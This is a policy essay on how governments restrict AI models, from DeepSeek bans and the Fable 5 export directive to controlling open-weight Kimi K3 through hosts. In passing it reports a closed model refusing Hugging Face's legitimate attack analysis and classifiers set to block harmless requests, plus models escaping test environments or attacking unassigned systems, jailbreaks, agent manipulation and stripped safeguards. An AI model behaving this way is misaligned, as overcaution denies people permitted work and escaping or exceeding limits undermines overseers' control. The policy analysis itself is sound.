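Many governments that left DeepSeek available to the public stopped their own staff from using it. On 24 January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use the chatbot. The Pentagon blocked it on its networks four days later, after some employees had used it for about two days. Australia, Taiwan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and others followed with bans or restrictions. Some companies, including Toyota and Australia's largest phone networks, did the same without being ordered to.

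In the most recent and broadest American measure, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products from their systems. The official notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. Its legal basis is a 2018 law on supply-chain risks in federal purchasing.

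The wording about third parties could make suppliers check what their software contains. A company that builds on DeepSeek's published model risks losing federal customers, even if it runs the model on its own computers and sends nothing to China. App store measures don't affect such a company. The order can therefore influence companies outside the government, but only those that want federal business.

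The order is dated 24 July, so it can't have been a response to the model DeepSeek released in October. News of the order came a couple of days after that release, according to Chen (2026) in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) describes the delay in making it public. Beijing complained that Washington was stretching the idea of national security, according to Mehrotra (2026) in *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies*.

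Most bans like this are based on who could see the data or on the developer's nationality rather than on the model's safety, so they give DeepSeek almost no reason to improve its safety practices.

### From federal computers to the whole market

The United States has already expanded one ban on official use into a nationwide sales ban. Kaspersky, a Russian company, makes antivirus software, which has deep access to a computer and downloads updates frequently. Congress and the Department of Homeland Security banned it from federal systems in 2017. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned its sale to anyone in the United States.

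The department used its rules on information and communications technology and services, which grew out of a 2019 executive order. The rules let it prohibit transactions that pose an unacceptable risk, if the technology comes from a company that a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The department reviews the technology, sends the company an initial finding, considers its reply and then issues a final decision. Kaspersky's case was the first to reach a final decision.

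A US sales ban barred Kaspersky from signing new American customers after 20 July 2024 and from supplying updates after 29 September. Existing users could keep using the software without penalty, but antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business and passed its customers to another company. Google later removed Kaspersky's apps from its store worldwide, although the ban covered only the United States. Kaspersky also faced pressure from other agencies, which blacklisted parts of the company and its executives.

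An AI service that runs on a developer's servers depends on continued supply even more than antivirus software does, but a downloaded model keeps working without updates. The Commerce Department's rules also don't cover labs in friendly countries, so they could not help against an unsafe model from France or Canada.

American courts might limit their use against chatbots too. In 2020 federal judges stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under the same emergency powers that support the 2019 order. Those powers do not cover the exchange of "informational materials", such as films and publications. A chatbot's maker could argue that its answers are informational materials, which would have been hard to argue for antivirus software.

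### TikTok and the law nobody enforced

Congress avoided that problem by passing a law specifically about apps, which President Biden signed in April 2024. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, app stores could no longer distribute or update the app, and hosting companies could no longer support it. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each American user who gained access through a violation. TikTok claimed about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion.

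The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok shut itself down in the United States on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The service came back the next day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law. He signed an order to that effect on 20 January.

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for more than three weeks despite the president's public promise that they would not be penalized, because they risked a fine that could have ruined them. They restored it only after the attorney general gave them the same assurance in writing. In Berlin, by contrast, the regulator wanted an app removed and the stores left it up.

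Trump extended the delay several times. The case ended in January 2026, a year after the deadline, when a new company took over TikTok's American business. American and other investors own most of it, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%, the most the law allows. Critics have questioned whether the new owners are independent enough of ByteDance, because they license TikTok's recommendation system from it.

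Whether the law worked is therefore debatable. ByteDance gave up control of a business it had said it would not sell, and it probably wouldn't have done so without the threat of a ban. But Congress wanted a sale within nine months, and the administration bargained over one for a further year without enforcing the ban. In terms of the earlier formula, the market was worth a great deal to ByteDance, but the chance that exclusion would hold depended on the president alone.

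Banning a leading AI model would be more like banning TikTok than banning Kaspersky, since companies and public services might already depend on the model. Kaspersky had few defenders in Washington, and its customers could quickly switch to another antivirus program. TikTok had 170 million users, and the president credited it with helping him win young voters.

### What the measures did to usage

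Good measurements are scarce. Christakis and Raj emphasize most a 960% rise in global downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face in the nine months after January 2025. These are downloads of the published weights, which no app measure covered, so the figure shows that DeepSeek became popular but not whether any block failed.

Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimates DeepSeek's share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but low in North America and Europe. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation at least partly held DeepSeek back in the West. That is plausible, but Westerners could also choose ChatGPT and its rivals, while American services were restricted or unavailable in Belarus and Russia. Comparing Italy with Germany, where the app stayed in the stores, would be a better test, but Christakis and Raj don't report that comparison.

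Pressure on Apple and Google also would not work in some countries. DeepSeek comes preinstalled or closely integrated on some Chinese phones, including Huawei's, so people there who use those phones don't need either company's app store to get it.

### Dangerous capabilities

Almost all of these cases were about privacy, sexual images or spying. A block that some people get around still reduces these harms. If nine out of ten people stop using a chatbot that mishandles their data, most of the harm stops too.

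That reasoning fails for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Someone determined to make one is the least likely to give up because an app was removed from a store. The attacker may also live in a country that hasn't blocked the model. A model running abroad could also break into Italian hospitals' computers even if Italy blocked its website.

Blocking is much better suited to AI safety when states use it to bargain with developers. Grok's developer added limits while the chatbot was blocked in three markets, and DeepSeek changed its data practices to get back into South Korea. A state could similarly suspend a chatbot until its developer hands over safety tests or lets inspectors examine the model. This would work best where the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it.

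The state would need a suitable law. The EU can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but most other countries have nothing comparable. The law should also make the breach easy to prove. Italy could act in two days because DeepSeek's documents were missing or inadequate, and Greece got DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative in a week by ordering only that. It could take months to prove that a model is dangerous, but very little time to prove that its developer has refused to submit test results.

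Delisting an app from an app store does not cut off all access to the model, because businesses usually connect through the API, which stays open.

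## Cutting off access to a model's API

Because a closed model runs only on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, the provider can refuse API requests at any time after release. It can refuse everyone, or only particular countries, customers or uses.

### What a provider must know about its users

A provider can shut a model down completely without knowing anything about its users, but it has to be able to tell users apart to cut off only some of them.

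| Cut-off by | What the provider must know | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Where the user is, which it can guess from an internet address, phone number or payment card | Routing traffic through another country, buying from a reseller |
| Customer | Who holds the account and who owns the company behind it | False identities, subsidiaries abroad |
| Nationality | The citizenship and residence status of each person who uses the account | Shared accounts |
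| Capability | What each request asks the model to do | Wording requests so that filters miss them |

Anthropic has used two of these methods on a single underlying model, which it released in June 2026 as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it gave Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, which gives those customers somewhat less privacy.

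Nationality is much harder to check, because most online services don't ask for a passport and a user's location is not a reliable guide to it. A Canadian on a work visa in Boston may share an internet address with American colleagues. If a company builds the model into its own product, the provider may know who the company is but not who uses the product.

### Limits that providers set themselves

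American labs restricted access from China before their government ordered them to. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would block their API traffic starting on 9 July. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but developers there had been using the API anyway. The block left a large gap, because Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its offer to customers in China had not changed. Chinese AI companies offered free usage and help with switching to developers who lost access.

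Anthropic doesn't serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere until it tightened its terms in September 2025. The new terms exclude any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore would therefore lose access, even if all its staff and customers were there.

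These limits have not kept out determined users. That same month, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that the attackers persuaded the model it was doing defensive security testing. Anthropic has also accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. A bill described in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) would have the US government advise companies on how to stop this.

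Most of this evidence comes from the labs, which can count only the accounts they catch. Companies with lawyers and reputations to protect probably obey the limits, so the limits may reduce ordinary business use in China much more than they reduce spying. Choosing customers individually does not remove the problem either. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecoms company.

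### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

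*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tried the exploit on, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's account is more specific than anything the government has said in public, but Anthropic also had the most to gain from playing down the problem.

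On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any foreign national. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

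The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

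Greenberg Traurig, the law firm that published *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, has since advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If labs collected users' nationalities, most American users could keep access under a similar order, but everyone would have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

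Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown, and Fortune (2026) reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained offline.

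Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. In return, according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards before release. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

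The US government obtained a technical change and testing commitments from a leading lab in 18 days, without a fine or a court case. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. How much the classifier improved safety depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

The threat also appears to have influenced at least one other lab. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Nobody has reported that a letter like Anthropic's prompted that decision.

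The choice of target raised suspicion. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but had asked for independent assessments and protection against political favouritism, neither of which came with the letter.

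### Is a model's answer an export?

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but had never issued one this broad. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The letter's legality therefore depends largely on whether a company exports or releases anything when it lets someone use a model.

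Rozenshtein considers whether the government is controlling the model's weights, its answers or any access to it. Export law fits the weights best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only foreign employees with direct access, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

The model's answers are a more promising legal basis for the government. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working attack code might qualify, and the provider plainly releases its answers to the user. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the models rather than particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Most of Fable 5's answers are also harmless, so to justify a complete ban the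 government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones, which was the original point of disagreement between the two sides.

The letter's terms best fit a control on access, but that reading has the weakest legal basis. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which remain on the department's website. In a 2016 rule, the department also said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees none of its weights, architecture or source code.

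The government would probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because someone who collects enough answers can reproduce some of the model's abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can, with effort, work backwards from object code to the human-readable source code, but the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. This comparison helps Anthropic only with foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. But an API doesn't send any part of the model abroad. The government's best answer is that large-scale distillation already happens, though this would justify limits on bulk users better than a ban on every foreigner.

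The letter's legal basis was also too narrow for its scope. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. That provision does not explain a ban on Canadians, even if officials had good reason to fear that those countries' spies would use the models. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

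Other American laws do not fit much better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law has the same exemption for informational materials that helped TikTok in 2020. The rules that the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky apply to technology coming into the United States.

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer power to regulate remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the department lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office,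 says only that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access.

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips through the cloud. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If Congress enacts a narrow version, courts might still have to decide whether it covers a model's API. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In November the Commerce Department separately restricted remote use of chips by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

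A court might well have rejected the ban on access, although judges often defer to the government on national security. No court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to overturn the directive. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority and cited the exemption for informational materials. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

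The department can therefore send another similar letter, which would raise the same legal doubts. A lab that has just lost its best product has a strong reason to negotiate rather than sue, because a case can take months.

### States that host no frontier lab

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic's staff and main assets are in the United States. In terms of the earlier formula, the lab stood to lose all its sales of two models, rather than one country's market, and it had almost no chance of being able to defy the order.

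Suppose instead that the French government concluded that Fable 5 was dangerous. France could try to block access to the model within its borders, and the European Commission could order Anthropic to withdraw it from the EU, but they would have to persuade the US government to get it withdrawn everywhere.

They also could not have turned Fable 5 back on. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost it without warning or contractual remedy. The 26 June exemption went to American institutions, and on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international partners. European officials complained about their dependence on decisions in Washington, and the French president warned that governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

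Competitors saw the shutdown as an opportunity. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train, so Z.ai must have started well before the directive.

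They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before June and had other causes, such as price, but it shows that customers who want an alternative to American APIs can easily find one.

Satellite navigation is a precedent for how allies may respond in the long run. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its system and China built one. Few countries could do the same with frontier AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced models, and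 the cost of training one rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

*Sovereign by necessity?* therefore recommends that other states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, share resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. A guarantee would help only if the host state kept to it in an emergency, when it would be most tempted to break it.

Open-weight models are a more dependable fallback, but they are less capable. In July, British and American government testers assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model that its developer planned to publish. In 41 tests against a widely used piece of browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times with their safeguards off. China could also stop its labs from publishing future models.

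This restraint has a drawback for AI safety. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and a letter like Lutnick's could not withdraw a downloaded copy.

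## Cloud hosting and download sites for open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, began selling access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Until then, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model or changed how it handled dangerous requests. Once other people had downloaded the weights, no company or government could do either to every copy. A government can still put pressure on the companies that distribute the model, run it for customers or build products on it.

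### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Even defenders of open models accept that a developer cannot undo publication. More than 270 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Anyone with the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards by retraining the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this sometimes takes only minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open model without its safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus in a lab. The model answered, though its answer may not have been a working recipe.

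The developer can no longer see what people do with the model. If an attacker runs Kimi K3 on their own computers, Moonshot has no records to check and no account to close.

Kimi K3 made these losses more serious because it performed nearly as well as the best closed models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* download page lists a score of 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work through a computer's command line, compared with 88.0% for Fable 5 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 was further behind on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, with 23.4% against Sol's 32.3%. Moonshot chose which tests to list and ran many of them itself.

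### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

The two tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines that a model must take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

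| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones: complete takeovers | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average.

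The testers called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their overall rating of Kimi K3's hacking skill comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was designed to have a route to the end. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

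Kimi K3 is probably more useful to a criminal than the gap between it and the closed models suggests. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do, while Kimi K3 attempted attacks with its own safeguards on. The gap may also be temporary. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found open models had been catching up with closed ones at hacking this year.

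The assessment covered only hacking, so it gives no indication of whether Kimi K3 could help someone make a pathogen.

### How much hardware Kimi K3 needs

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator normally loads all of its weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Two steps give a rough minimum number of chips:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

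accelerators = memory ÷ memory per accelerator, rounded up

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits (half a byte) each. If all of them were stored that way, the model would take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). The actual download is 1,560 GB, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), because Moonshot stores some weights in more than 4 bits.

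Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 GB of memory, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, so six B300s can hold the model's 1,560 GB of weights. The model also needs memory for the conversations it is processing, and *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight.

Llama 2-Chat 13B, an older open model from Meta, makes a useful comparison.

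| | Kimi K3 | Llama 2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,800 billion | 13 billion |
| Memory at 4 bits per weight | 1,400 GB (1,560 GB in practice) | 6.5 GB |
| B300 accelerators, 288 GB each | 6 for the weights, 8 in practice | 1, with about 98% of its memory unused |
| Older H100 accelerators, 80 GB each | 20 for the weights, 32 in one real run | 1 |
| Fits on a good laptop | No | Yes |

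Hyperstack (2026), a cloud company, actually ran the model on 32 H100s, which it rented out for $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving many customers efficiently.

Few people own eight B300s, so almost anyone who wants Kimi K3 has to use somebody else's service or rent the machines. Cloud companies are therefore a point of control for Kimi K3, but not for a model the size of Llama 2-Chat 13B. The rent would not stop a criminal, since ten hours on Hyperstack's machines would cost $640. A criminal would have more trouble if governments had told cloud companies everywhere to refuse the job.

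That control has gaps even for a model this large. A company that sells Kimi K3 as a ready-made service knows which model it is running, but a company that rents out bare machines may not. Users can also shrink the model to about 700 GB by storing it at 2 bits per weight, though its answers would get worse. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each small piece of text, so an owner willing to accept slower output could keep the rest in cheaper, slower memory. Newer chips also hold more, so weights that fill 20 H100s fit on six B300s. A government that relies on cloud companies to control a very large model should expect that control to weaken over a few years.

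### Who is still within reach

Download sites are the first place most people look for a new model. Hugging Face is an American company, so an American order could make it remove Kimi K3's files. But Moonshot also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, and Alibaba would have no reason to obey. The files total 1,560 GB, which takes only about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, so a removal order would have to come almost immediately to keep copies scarce. A later order would mainly inconvenience people who had not yet downloaded the model.

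Commercial hosts are a better target because they run the model continuously and can change how they run it. Willison found seven companies selling access to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A host can check who its customers are, keep records, and add classifiers like those Anthropic built for Fable 5. Ansari found that such controls can survive retraining, though only while the user still needs the host.

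Moonshot's licence also gives it some leverage over the larger hosts. A company that sells access to models, and that took in more than $20 million over twelve months together with its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot therefore has income to lose from its open model as well as from its own API. In the earlier hypothetical example, the open-weight lab ignored a safety rule because the market was worth only $15 million to it. A lab that earned $100 million there from hosting and licences, and faced a 60% chance of losing it, would have an expected loss of $60 million, twice the cost of testing.

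Firms that build products on open models are also easy to reach once a government knows who they are. PBS reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a new product on a Moonshot model. Other firms may not disclose which model they use, and customers usually can't tell from the product. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track.

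Large users can host a model themselves, and a government can reach them through procurement rules and sector regulators. Senator Tom Cotton complained in a letter to the administration that Microsoft, a major federal supplier, was considering DeepSeek for one of its workplace assistants. The Pentagon already bars its contractors from using DeepSeek.

The committee's chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning and which later cost taxpayers billions to remove. Replacing a model should usually be cheaper. A company that uses one through an API can often switch by changing a few settings, and Moonshot made its API compatible with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison better fits a company that has spent months adapting a model's weights to its own data.

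### The argument over Chinese models

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models well before Kimi K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability. The Decoder reports that the Commerce Department had also drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models by that summer, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them.

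Kimi K3 revived these plans. Officials accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the timing made Fable 5 an unlikely source. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 appeared, which supports his view but does not rule out copying from older Claude models.

Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese labs, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder summarised. Microsoft published the industry's open letter on 24 July. The signatories, which came to include Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, argued that open models increase competition, give customers control over their own data and help defenders against AI-assisted attacks. The letter does not mention China. Many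 signatories would also gain financially from open models, since Nvidia sells chips to those who run them and cloud companies rent out the machines.

A new group called the Little Tech Association, representing almost 200 companies, asked the administration more directly not to cut off Chinese models, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive.

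Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics of the closed labs, including David Sacks, had warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the biggest companies from competitors. In a statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban. He argued that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

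MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with Amodei about testing but suspects that the action on distillation would fall mainly on Anthropic's Chinese competitors. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) proposes that models from any country should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before being offered on the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model later if further testing found a problem. MacCarthy adds that China could hardly object in principle, because it screens models before they launch.

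MacCarthy cites the British and American assessment as evidence that such tests are feasible. It shows that governments can test a foreign model within a week of its launch, but they tested only one of MacCarthy's three risks, and that one incompletely. For open models, testers would also have to change their method, removing the safeguards before measuring what the model can do, because an attacker would remove them.

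### Whether a ban stops only the law-abiding

The most common objection to MacCarthy's proposal is that a ban on a dangerous open model would stop honest companies but not criminals, who would download it anyway. MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun laws, yet countries ban guns, child abuse images and stolen card numbers with some success. In MacCarthy's view, a ban would push a dangerous model into the criminal underworld, where ordinary people would not bother to look for it. Users would also need a download site and usually a cloud company to run the model on, and American law can reach many of both.

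The memory calculation supports MacCarthy for models as large as Kimi K3 and the critics for small ones. The comparison with guns is also weaker than it looks, because guns can't be copied as easily as model weights. MacCarthy concedes that the main difficulty is facilities and users abroad, and hopes to solve it through cooperation with China.

But the objection holds only if all the danger comes from people who mean harm. A model can also cause harm while an honest company is using it, by attacking systems it was never told to attack, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did during tests. MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Honest companies will probably run most of the world's AI agents, so a rule that only honest companies obey would still prevent many accidents of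 this kind. Amodei's statement lists alignment problems among the risks of open models, but its argument that a business ban would achieve nothing applies only to deliberate misuse.

The same reasoning applies to hidden flaws. Cotton warned that developers could plant backdoors in open models, which are behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Cotton also warned that audits give only limited assurance. The victims of a backdoor would be the companies using the model, and they would obey a ban.

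A ban on Chinese models would also have drawbacks for security. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model refused because the request looked like hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it ran on its own computers, which a ban would have prevented.

The case for a ban is therefore strongest for a large model with serious alignment problems and weakest for a small model whose main danger is what one malicious person could learn from it.

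### Legal routes and what Washington has decided

Officials and commentators suggested several ways to restrict Chinese open models under American law.

| Route | What it could do | Main difficulty | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | Restrict business dealings that involve Chinese models | Exemption for "informational materials", which helped TikTok in 2020 | Not used |
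| Supply-chain rules, as with Kaspersky | Prohibit sales and perhaps hosting | Could not help against labs in friendly countries | Drafted in 2025, not issued |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Stop Americans from supplying a listed lab without a licence | Controls exports, while a download brings a model into the country | No listings over distillation by mid-October |
| Order on hosts | Make hosts guarantee security and accept liability | No host can honestly guarantee the security of a model it did not train | Considered, not issued |
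| Trade-commission exclusion | Keep out products that infringe American intellectual property | Concerns copying rather than safety | Suggested by MacCarthy |
| Federal purchasing rules | Keep models out of government systems and suppliers' products | Affects only those who sell to the government | In force for DeepSeek, wider bills pending |

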